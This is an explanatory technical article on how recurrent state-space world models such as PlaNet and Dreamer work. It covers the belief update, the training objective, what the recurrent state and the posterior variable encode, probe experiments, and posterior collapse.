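# Interpreting latent states and posterior variables in learned world models

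## How a recurrent state-space world model works

A world model is a learned model that predicts an agent's future observations, and often its rewards, from past observations and actions. World models are used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Much of that trial and error can happen inside the model, where mistakes do little harm. The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is one design for a world model. It appeared in 2018 in an agent called PlaNet and was then used in three versions of a successor called Dreamer. At every step, an RSSM updates a deterministic vector that carries memory and a random variable that each new observation corrects. The model learns to use both for prediction without any labels for what they represent, so researchers have to work that out separately.

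### Partial observability and belief

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, tested PlaNet on six tasks. In one, the agent sees only camera images and has to swing a pole upright by pushing the cart it is hinged to left or right along a rail. The camera is fixed, so the cart can move out of view, and the current image then contains nothing about its position. Even when the cart is visible, a single image shows where it is but not how fast it is moving. An agent that chose each action from the latest image alone would do badly, so the agent has to carry information forward from earlier images.

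The formal name for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the environment is in a true state $s_t$, which the agent never receives. The agent takes an action $a_t$, the state changes with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the agent gets an observation $x_t$ drawn from $O(x_t\mid s_t)$. The best possible summary of the past is the belief, the exact probability distribution over true states given all observations and actions so far. Bayes' rule gives its update:

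$$b_t(s)\;\propto\;O(x_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, and the factor in front reweights the result by how well each state accounts for the new observation. When the cart leaves the frame, the belief spreads out over the positions beyond the edge, then quickly narrows to a peak once the cart comes back.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) is built around this loop and argues that competent behaviour needs an internal belief and a way of updating it. The exact update requires $P$ and $O$, which an agent working from pixels does not have, and a sum over every possible state. An RSSM replaces $P$, $O$ and the sum with trained networks. Hafner and colleagues compared their model to a non-linear Kalman filter (the Kalman filter performs the exact Bayesian update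 when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian) and described its encoder as inferring an "approximate belief". PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a later guide to a widely used software library, instead uses "belief" for the deterministic memory vector, which is not a probability distribution. How close any part of an RSSM comes to the true $b_t$ is an empirical question.

### One time step

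The version of the equations in most common use comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper that introduced DreamerV3:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent update:}\quad & h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t\sim p(\hat x_t\mid h_t,z_t)\\
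\text{reward predictor:}\quad & \hat r_t\sim p(\hat r_t\mid h_t,z_t)\\
\text{continuation predictor:}\quad & \hat c_t\sim p(\hat c_t\mid h_t,z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step starts by computing the new recurrent state $h_t$ from the previous recurrent state $h_{t-1}$, the previous stochastic latent $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action, without using the new image. The function $f$ that does this is a recurrent network, usually a gated recurrent unit, whose learned gates control how much of $h_{t-1}$ is kept. In PlaNet, $h_t$ was a vector of 200 numbers.

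A small network then uses only $h_t$ to compute the prior, a probability distribution over the stochastic latent. In PlaNet, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 30 Gaussian variables, while later versions output probabilities over a fixed set of categories.

An encoder then combines the image $x_t$ with $h_t$ to produce the posterior, a second distribution over the same variable. The model draws a sample $z_t$ from it. $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state, which three further networks take as input. The decoder rebuilds the image, the reward predictor outputs the reward, and the continuation predictor outputs the probability that the episode continues.

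Since $x_t$ does not enter the recurrent update, $h_t$ contains nothing about the current image beyond what the past and the last action already implied. An observation can reach the memory only one step later, through the sampled $z_t$. Hafner and colleagues chose this design to block a deterministic shortcut from input to reconstruction. The history influences everything downstream only through $h_t$ and $z_t$, so if the model retains where the cart went, that information is in those two variables.

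The posterior differs from the belief in two ways. First, it is a distribution over the model's own latent variables, which have no units and no given correspondence to positions or speeds. Second, it depends on $h_t$, which is computed from particular earlier samples, whereas the Bayesian update averages over every state the environment might have been in. If the same model runs twice on the same images and actions, the samples can differ, so $h_t$ and the posterior can differ too, even though the exact belief would be the same.

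(Readers who go to the original papers should watch the letters. The first Dreamer paper writes $p$ for the posterior and $q$ for the learned prior, the reverse of later usage.)

### What training rewards

Ideally, training would adjust the networks to make the recorded observations and rewards as probable as possible, given the actions. Computing that probability means integrating over every possible sequence of latents, which is out of reach for a non-linear model. The usual way around it is to rewrite the integral as an average over samples from the posterior and apply Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result is a lower bound that training can push up:

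$$\ln p(x_{1:T},r_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]\Big].$$

The later Dreamer versions add a matching term for continuation.

The reconstruction term favours latent states from which the decoder can rebuild the image. In early versions, which use a Gaussian decoder, this term amounts to squared pixel error, so a large patch of moving background can contribute more to it than a small ball that the task depends on. The reward term favours latent states that predict reward, regardless of how many pixels the relevant detail occupies.

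The last term subtracts the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which measures how far the observation moved the distribution away from the prediction made from $h_t$. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose $z_t$ had only two values, and the posterior puts 0.99 on one of them. If the prior gave each value probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.64 nats. If the prior had already given that value 0.9, the divergence is only about 0.07 nats. The term therefore mainly penalizes information in $z_t$ that comes from the new image and could not be predicted from the memory $h_t$.

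Training can reduce this KL divergence by improving the prior or by having the posterior take less information from the image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the DreamerV2 paper, describes both effects and adds that penalizing the divergence encourages the model to reuse information from past steps. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 give the two effects different weights (KL balancing), and PlaNet and DreamerV3 ignore divergences below a small threshold (free bits).

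The latent state encodes a quantity such as a cart's speed to the extent that doing so helps rebuild images, predict rewards or lower the divergence, because the objective includes no direct term for such quantities. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent representations on 14 tasks. They found that the agent's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, so an RSSM's latent state primarily encodes image information.

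A recurrent state-space model (RSSM) can be trained without reconstructing its observations. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three agents that have the same recurrent dynamics but tie the latent state to observations in different ways. DreamerV3 reconstructs the image, while a variant called R2-Dreamer instead aligns a projection of the latent state with the encoder's output. A finding about what an RSSM represents is therefore specific to the objective it was trained with.

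### Imagined rollouts and the policy

Once trained, the model can run without observations. An imagined rollout starts from a posterior latent state that the model computed on a stored sequence. The policy picks an action, the recurrent update produces the next $h$, and the prior supplies the next $z$ because there is no image from which to compute a posterior. The reward and continuation predictors take the new latent state as input, and the cycle repeats. DreamerV2 can run 2,500 rollouts of 15 steps each in parallel on one graphics processor because it doesn't have to generate images.

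The decoder can turn predicted latent states into images that people can inspect. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the first Dreamer paper, the model receives five images and then only the actions for the next 45 steps, and the decoded frames stay close to the real ones. However, an accurate frame doesn't show which numbers in the latent state produced it.

Dreamer's policy takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input and outputs a distribution over actions. A second network, the critic, takes the same input and estimates future reward. Both learn mostly from imagined rollouts, where $z_t$ is sampled from the prior. When the agent acts in the real environment, the policy receives $z_t$ sampled from the posterior instead. The policy therefore works only to the extent that the two distributions are similar, which is another reason for including the KL term that pulls them together.

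In DreamerV2, the world model stays fixed while the policy learns, so the policy must use whatever latent state the prediction objective produced. But according to PyTorch, the maintained version of DreamerV3 also fits the critic on replayed real sequences, and this extra term can pass gradients back into the RSSM. Some information about expected return may then enter the latent state because the critic needs it rather than because it helps predict anything in the image.

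### From PlaNet to Dreamer 4

PlaNet had no policy network. At each step it searched for a good action sequence by sampling 1,000 candidates, rolling each one out 12 steps in latent space, and refining the search around the best 100. Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the model needed both its deterministic and stochastic parts. A purely stochastic state has trouble holding information over many steps because every transition adds noise, and a purely deterministic state cannot represent several possible futures. Both parts helped on all six tasks, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. The researchers were unsure why the stochastic part mattered so much, but suggested that the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state, or that the noise makes plans more robust.

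In 2019, Dreamer replaced the search with a policy trained in imagination. It averaged a score of 823 across 20 control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. In 2020, DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian latents with a vector of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. It was the first agent to reach human-level performance on the 55-game Atari benchmark by learning purely inside a separately trained world model. DreamerV3 kept the categorical latents and added techniques that let one configuration handle more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. *Nature* published the DreamerV3 paper in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

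Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, does not use an RSSM. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) judged the earlier architecture fast and accurate in narrow environments but unable to fit complex real-world data. Dreamer 4 compresses video frames with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. A second transformer learns to remove noise from corrupted frames and predicts the next compressed frame. The model has no recurrent vector $h$ and no learned prior and posterior joined by a KL term, so findings about $h$ and $z$ in DreamerV3 cannot be assumed to hold for Dreamer 4 without new tests.

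Most of the largest world models of 2026 have also moved away from recurrent state-space designs. The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts video diffusion models, which generate frames directly in pixel space, among the most promising approaches. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents NVIDIA's family of transformer-based models for language, images, video, audio and actions. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists sizes up to 64 billion parameters, compared with 400 million for the largest DreamerV3 model in the 2023 paper. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's simulator of worlds that a user can enter and steer in real time. Small planning models have made a similar move, and all three that *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) evaluates predict with six-block transformers.

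RSSMs remain a standard choice where an agent has to learn control from a modest amount of its own experience. The clearest examples are in robotics, where papers from the second half of 2026 build on DreamerV3 or a close relative to control a planetary lander (*DreamLander* (2026)), a quadrotor (*DiffDreamer* (2026)) and a humanoid that crosses obstacles (*DWMP* (2026)). *NashDreamer* (2026) uses an RSSM for games with hidden information, a very pure form of partial observability. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents the recurrent update, prior, posterior and decoder as the generic recipe for a world model.

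### Four claims about a latent state

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual description of the two variables, in which $h$ carries memory and $z$ captures uncertainty. This is a fair account of why the designers split the state, but it does not establish what information a trained network stores in each variable. More specific claims are ambiguous too. For example, "the latent state represents where the cart is" could mean at least four things.

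It could mean that an outside observer can decode the cart's position from $h_t$ and $z_t$, for instance with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a known quantity from frozen latent states. This is a fairly weak claim about information, since the raw image also contains the position of any cart in view, and nobody would say the image contains a model of the cart.

A stronger claim is that the world model uses the cart's position. This is stronger because a quantity can be easy to decode without affecting anything the model computes. If the model does use the position, the decoder, the reward predictor, the policy or the next recurrent update must depend on the part of the latent state that encodes it, and changing that part should change that component's output as a different cart position would.

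Someone might also mean that the position persists in imagined rollouts. While images keep arriving, each one can refresh the latent state, so a reading may look stable only because of the new images. In an imagined rollout, the prior predicts the latent state without any images to refresh it. Dreamer's policy learns mostly in such rollouts, so a reading that holds only while images arrive is weak evidence of what the policy learned from.

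The remaining claim is that a latent variable describes the agent itself. Suppose the cart were a walking robot and the latent state tracked the angle of its knee. The knee is part of the agent's body, but it also appears in every frame, and a model trained to reconstruct frames would encode it for that reason alone. The variable would count as a self-description only if it represented a property of the system itself and the system used it as information about itself.

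## What the deterministic recurrent state carries

An RSSM computes its prior over the next stochastic latent from the recurrent state $h_t$ alone. If $h_t has lost a past detail that would improve the prediction, the model cannot recover it until a new observation shows it again. Training therefore favors keeping some of the past in $h_t$, but we can't infer from this which details a trained network keeps, or in what form.

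### Why prediction favours a sufficient summary

Control theorists call a summary of the past an information state if the full history would add nothing useful to it. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the conditions. Write $H_t$ for the history of observations and actions, and $\sigma_t$ for a summary that the agent updates at each step. The summary is an information state if, for every action, it predicts the reward and the next observation as well as the full history does:

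$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid H_t,a_t]=\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid \sigma_t,a_t],\qquad P(x_{t+1}\mid H_t,a_t)=P(x_{t+1}\mid \sigma_t,a_t).$$

An agent that chooses its actions from such a summary can do as well as one with access to the entire history.

It may seem odd that predicting one step ahead is enough, since some details only matter much later. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, spell out the reason. Leaving out the actions, the probability of a longer future is a product of one-step probabilities:

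$$p(x_{t+1},x_{t+2}\mid\sigma_t)=p(x_{t+1}\mid\sigma_t)\;p(x_{t+2}\mid\sigma_{t+1}).$$

The agent computes $\sigma_{t+1}$ from $\sigma_t$ and $x_{t+1}$. So if a colour in the current image will matter in 50 steps, the summary $\sigma$ has to hold it at every step in between, or the prediction at step 50 gets worse. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) states the general result that a recurrent network can predict the next symbol as well as possible only if its state contains all the past information that helps predict the entire future.

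An RSSM's objective covers both conditions, because the model predicts rewards and the KL term trains $h_t$ to predict the next latent. The reward condition is not redundant, because a state can forecast observations well and still lose a distinction that affects reward or the choice of action, as Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) lists PlaNet and Dreamer among the methods that learn this kind of predictive recurrent summary, and cites a proof that such a summary is sufficient for optimal control.

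The proof assumes a summary that predicts perfectly, which a trained $h_t$ does not do. Gregor and colleagues argue that one-step prediction gives a weak training signal for memory. In a realistic scene, the last few frames nearly determine the next one, so a model can get a very low error without long-term memory, and the gradient that would improve its memory almost vanishes. They instead trained a recurrent agent (not an RSSM) to predict frames several steps ahead. Up to a certain distance, predicting further ahead made it easier for a separate decoder to recover the agent's position and a map of its surroundings from the recurrent state.

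Hafner and colleagues had a related concern about PlaNet, that a model with limited capacity might learn good one-step predictions at the expense of longer ones. They designed an extra multi-step term for the objective, called latent overshooting, but the RSSM did well enough without it and they left it out of the final agent. PlaNet's six control tasks are not a demanding test of long-term memory, so this is only weak evidence that one-step training is enough in general.

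Even a perfectly sufficient summary need not be the belief. The belief meets both conditions, but so does a complete recording of the history, which stores everything without compressing it. Some problems also allow a summary simpler than the belief. Sinha and Mahajan's example is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The spread of the belief then changes over time independently of the observations, so the agent only has to track the mean. A trained network can also keep more information than it needs. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) derives discrete states from a recurrent network and describes them as refinements of the smallest predictive set, so they may separate two histories that predict exactly the same future.

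### Two boxes and two hints

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in a left box or a right box. Two independent hints arrive, each correct 80% of the time, and both point left. If the object is on the left, the probability of getting these hints is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is on the right, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Given both hints, the probability that the object is on the left is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

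A network could store the probability, 0.94, or the log-odds, $\ln(0.64/0.04)\approx 2.77$, from which the probability can be calculated. Log-odds are convenient for a recurrent network because each left hint adds $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ and each right hint subtracts the same amount. *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* (2018) gives the general form, in which each new observation adds a term to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

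Suppose one entry of $h$ is exactly this log-odds value, and a researcher looks for the belief with a linear probe, which can only output a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. The probe can fit the log-odds perfectly, but to predict the probability it has to fit a straight line to an S-shaped curve. If the number of left hints minus the number of right hints takes each whole value from −4 to 4 equally often, the best line explains about 93% of the variance. But it gives 0.81 where the true probability is 0.94, and an impossible 1.12 when left hints lead by four. The researcher might conclude that the network tracks the belief only roughly, even though it tracks it exactly as log-odds.

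Trained networks don't always represent beliefs as log-odds. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from small random processes. They could calculate the correct belief after every symbol. For one process with three hidden states, a linear map plus a constant recovered the belief probabilities themselves from the network's activations. The same fit on untrained networks had high error, so the match came from training.

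Other processes in the same study have no finite set of ordinary hidden states, so a belief over such states would need infinitely many entries. The networks instead held a short vector that predicts the future equally well. Its update rule comes from the mathematics of quantum systems, though the networks ran on ordinary computers. A trained network can therefore hold a sufficient summary that is not a probability distribution over hidden states. These networks had no actions to choose and no images to encode, so we can't infer from them which encoding an RSSM uses. Still, researchers should test for more than one encoding before concluding that $h$ lacks a belief.

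### When an observation reaches the memory

The recurrent state lags one observation behind the encoder. Suppose the two hints arrive as observations $x_1$ and $x_2$. The sample $z_1$ can carry the first hint into $h_2$, which can then hold log-odds of 1.39, or a probability of 0.8. $h_2$ contains only what the model could predict about the second hint, which is that it will point left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The encoder then combines $h_2$ with $x_2$, the model samples $z_2$, and $h_3$ is the first recurrent state that can hold the full log-odds of 2.77.

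This affects how to label the data for a probe. If the label at step 2 is the belief after the second hint, it is 0.94 when that hint points left and 0.5 when it points right. $h_2$ is the same in both cases, so the best a probe on $h_2$ alone can do is output 0.8 for both, however good the network is. A fair test would compare $h_t$ with the belief before $x_t$ arrives, or compare $h_t$ and $z_t$ together with the belief afterwards. When the environment changes between steps, the right target for $h_t$ is the old belief updated for the dynamics but not yet for the new observation.

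The memory also depends on how well each sample conveys the observation. A detail that the encoder leaves out of $z_t$ never reaches $h_{t+1}$. Sampling can also add errors. If $z_t$ reversed a hint 10% of the time, the version reaching the memory would be correct only 74% of the time, and the right amount to add for it would fall from 1.39 to about 1.05. So $h$ is at best a sufficient summary of the samples and actions, and it can be a poorer summary of the images.

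### Beliefs in networks trained to predict value

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information a recurrent network's hidden state contains about the exact belief. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the Q-function, which is the total future reward expected from each action, with later rewards counting for less. In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this while it walks down a corridor of length 50.

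The researchers estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maze has 102 non-terminal states, so the maximum under an optimal policy is $\log_2 102\approx6.67$ bits. The mutual information rose during training, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Networks with higher mutual information tended to collect more reward (linear correlation 0.82), and none below 5 bits reached the highest possible return.

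In this maze every move succeeds, so the exact belief always puts all its probability on one state. The 6.5 bits therefore show that the networks tracked the agent's position and the first observation, but not whether they represented uncertainty. In a second version of the maze, the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time. Mutual information and reward again rose together, with a weaker correlation of 0.55. The pattern also held in a continuous environment where the agent had to climb a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude.

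Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden state held more information about the belief over the relevant variables and less about the belief over the irrelevant ones. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them.

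These networks learned to predict value, not observations. An RSSM trained to reconstruct the noisy readings would benefit from tracking the irrelevant variables as they drift, since their past values help predict the next reading. The rise in relevant information during training could plausibly carry over to world models, but there is less reason to expect the decline in irrelevant information to do so.

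*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, which also studied recurrent networks that learn to estimate value, gives another reason for caution. A linear map could approximate the belief from the trained networks' activity, but the same was true of random networks with suitable starting weights. A random recurrent network mixes its past inputs, which can be enough for a decoder to approximate the belief. Only the trained networks' activity changed over time as a belief would. The rise in bits that Lambrechts and colleagues saw during training is therefore better evidence of learning than the final number.

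### What an RSSM retains about a maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) ran the most direct test on an RSSM in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. An agent in their Memory Maze sees a first-person view and has to find coloured objects repeatedly, so it benefits from remembering where the objects and walls are. They trained DreamerV2's RSSM on recorded episodes, froze it, and trained a probe to predict either the wall layout or the object positions from $h$ and $z$ together, along with the agent's true position and orientation. They scored only the second half of each 1,000-step episode, when the agent had had time to explore.

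| Model | Walls correct, 9×9 maze | Walls correct, 15×15 maze | Object error, 9×9 maze | Object error, 15×15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM, usual training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| RSSM, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Network trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

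Training usually resets the recurrent state to zero at the start of each 48-step sequence. The "carried over" version keeps the state from one sequence to the next, which improved every score. The object error is a mean squared error, so lower is better.

In the small maze, the latent state clearly contained information about walls and objects that were out of view. The probe also received $z_t$, but $z_t$ depends only on $h_t$ and the current image, so any information in it about earlier images must have come through $h_t$. A probe on an untrained RSSM barely beat the constant guess, so the result depended on training. A linear probe did poorly, and Pasukonis and colleagues needed a network with four hidden layers, partly because the probe had to combine the latent state with the agent's position. The result doesn't show that the RSSM stores anything like a floor plan.

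In the large maze, the RSSM's state predicted walls barely better than the current image did, though it did better on objects. The corresponding Dreamer agent scored 33.2 in the small maze, where a human player scored 26.4. In the large maze, Dreamer scored 5.6, the human player 67.7, and IMPALA, an agent without a world model, 17.7. Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that IMPALA learns to retain only what the task needs, while Dreamer's world model is trained to retain as much as possible about the environment and so cannot retain it for as long.

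The results of another experiment are consistent with this explanation. When the researchers also trained the RSSM to predict the object positions, Dreamer's score rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11×11 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the 15×15 maze. A recurrent state of the same size could evidently hold more task-relevant information than the usual objective had put into it. The design of the memory also matters. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) presents a world model with a different memory core that performed about as well as Dreamer in the 9×9 maze and much better in the three larger mazes.

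### Does memory need a deterministic path?

The usual evidence for giving memory its own deterministic vector comes from PlaNet, where the full RSSM beat both a purely stochastic and a purely deterministic version. Hafner and colleagues acknowledged that a purely stochastic model could in theory hold information reliably by learning zero variance for some of its variables, but thought the optimizer might not find this solution. The comparison measured reward, so it shows that the deterministic path helps the agent but not what $h$ contains.

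Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, changed how the memory updates. In a gated recurrent unit, each entry of $h$ becomes a mixture of its old value and a new candidate $\tilde h_t$:

$$h_t=u_t\odot\tilde h_t+(1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate $u_t$ normally lies between 0 and 1, so old values fade. With a gate of 0.05, only about 8% of the original value is left after 50 steps. In Variational Sparse Gating, the model samples each gate as exactly 0 or 1, so it either copies an entry unchanged or replaces it. An extra loss term controls how often it replaces entries.

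The researchers tested this in an arena where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to push objects into a goal area. They counted how often an agent saw an object but never got it to the goal, which may mean it lost track of the object's position. In the basic arena, this happened with 14.7% of the objects DreamerV2 saw and 1.4% of those the sparse version saw. With two randomly moving distractors, the figures were 35.9% and 9.7%. The sparse agent may also have been better at pushing, so memory may not explain all of the difference. But when the researchers ran the models forward without new images, DreamerV2's predictions distorted the objects' shapes and sometimes changed their colours, while the sparse model's predictions preserved colours and locations.

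They also built a version with no separate deterministic vector. It has one stochastic state, and the gates control which entries are resampled and which are copied. On standard control tasks, it performed about as well as DreamerV2 overall, better on some and worse on others. This qualifies PlaNet's result, because it shows that a stochastic state can support memory if the model can leave parts of it unchanged. PlaNet's stochastic version probably did poorly because it resampled the whole state at every step. The separate vector still seems to help when there is more to keep track of, since the single-state version did not perform well in the larger arenas.

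## What the posterior variable carries

The decoder, the reward predictor and the policy all receive the recurrent state $h_t$ along with $z_t$, so $z_t$ doesn't have to describe the whole scene. If $h_t$ already encodes the layout of a room, the decoder can reconstruct the walls from it, and $z_t$ only has to supply what could not be predicted from $h_t$, such as a door that has just opened. But $z_t$ may encode the walls as well, because the KL term penalizes only the information in $z_t$ that $h_t$ failed to predict.

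### What the KL term measures

Suppose $z$ has two values, and the encoder outputs the posterior (0.9, 0.1) for the current image. If the prior was (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37\text{ nats}.$$

If the prior was already (0.9, 0.1), both logarithms are zero, so the divergence is zero and the image did not change the prediction made from memory. If the prior was (0.1, 0.9), the image reversed the prediction and the divergence is about 1.76 nats. The posterior is the same in both cases, so a probe that receives only $z$ cannot show whether the image changed the prediction.

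Averaged over many steps, the divergence limits how much the image can add. Let $m(z\mid h)$ be the average of the posteriors over all the images that could follow a given $h$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\big]=I(z;x\mid h)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[m(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\big].$$

The conditional mutual information $I(z;x\mid h)$ is the information $z$ provides about the image once $h$ is known. The last term measures how badly the prior fits the average posterior. It cannot be negative, so the average KL divergence is an upper bound on $I(z;x\mid h)$. Hafner and colleagues derived this bound for the first Dreamer. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) proves the exact decomposition for a different kind of model.

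Suppose the posterior is (0.9, 0.1) for half the images and (0.1, 0.9) for the other half, so the average posterior is (0.5, 0.5). With a prior of (0.5, 0.5), the average divergence is 0.37 nats, all of which is information $z$ carries about the image. With a prior of (0.7, 0.3), the average divergence rises to 0.46 nats, but the extra 0.09 nats come from the mismatch between the prior and the average posterior, and $z$ carries no more information about the image than before.

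These two contributions are usually hard to tell apart in a trained model, but games of chance make it easier. *NashDreamer* uses the fact that an ideal model's average divergence at a random event with $K$ equally likely outcomes is $\ln K$, or about 1.79 nats for a die roll. A lower value means the posterior depends only weakly on the outcome. A much higher value means the prior does not track the posterior, although a small excess can arise when different histories lead to different latent values for the same outcome.

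The new information in $z$ can also concern reward. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a model similar to an RSSM for a simulated lunar lander. Its reward predictor trains only on posterior states, so it learns to predict each step's reward from a state that includes information from the resulting observation. If the evidence of a successful landing is in the part of $z$ that $h$ cannot predict, a sample from the prior can match it only by chance.

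### Posterior collapse

An encoder can bring the KL term to zero by ignoring the image and copying the prior, but then $z$ carries no new information. Researchers call this posterior collapse. They first studied it in variational autoencoders, which have an encoder, a latent variable and a decoder but usually no memory. Collapse is more likely when the decoder is flexible enough to model the data without the latent variable.

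Complete collapse would be especially damaging in an RSSM. Because $h$ receives images only through $z$, the model would have to predict everything from its actions. Partial collapse, in which some of the variables in $z$ stop carrying information, would be harder to notice. *DSWM* (2026), which uses an RSSM to position drones that carry mobile-network base stations, reports that collapse was the main stability risk during training.

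The value of the training objective doesn't show whether collapse has happened. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) showed that models with the same lower bound can use their latent variables very differently. For example, one model might have a KL divergence of 5 nats per image and a reconstruction loss 5 nats lower than that of a second model, whose KL divergence is zero. Both models have the same bound, but only the first has an informative $z$.

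A better encoder will not always prevent posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable in the generative model, which roughly means that the data are equally likely whatever value the variable takes. Collapse can also be hard to reverse. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which trains a network (not an RSSM) on visual puzzles, parts of the latent whose KL divergence fell to zero never recovered. The suggested reason is that once a part carries no information, the rest of the network stops learning how to use it, so there is no benefit to the encoder putting information back.

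A KL divergence above zero is only weak evidence that $z$ is informative, because a badly fitted prior would also keep the divergence above zero. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports that the divergence settled at a non-zero plateau, and interprets this as confirmation that $z$ captures irreducible uncertainty. More convincingly, the paper also reports that sampling $z$ from the prior produced different but anatomically valid movements, so $z$ did affect the output.

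### Free bits, KL balancing and categorical variables

The designers of Dreamer changed several settings that affect how much information $z$ holds.

| Setting | Dreamer, control tasks | DreamerV2, Atari | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in $z$ | 30 Gaussian | 32 categorical, 32 classes each | Categorical, 16 to 96 classes each |
| KL threshold | 3 nats | None | 1 nat |
| KL weight for training the prior | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
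| KL weight for training the posterior | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The DreamerV3 values are the same in the 2023 paper and in the *Nature* version, where Hafner and colleagues write the two KL losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat the distribution it is applied to as fixed, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prior towards the posterior and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the posterior towards the prior.

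The maximum in each loss implements free bits, a technique from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016). It sets a minimum number of nats for each group of latent variables, so that using fewer does not improve the objective. In DreamerV3, both losses are constant below 1 nat, so they have no gradient there. If the two-valued $z$ from the earlier example were the model's only latent variable, a divergence of 0.37 nats would give the same KL losses as a divergence of zero. The posterior could keep that much new information without a penalty, and the KL losses would not correct the prior.

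*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* specifies that the free-bits threshold applies to the sum over all categorical variables. Free bits therefore protect the total information in $z$ but not the information in any particular variable, so one variable can carry all the protected information while others collapse.

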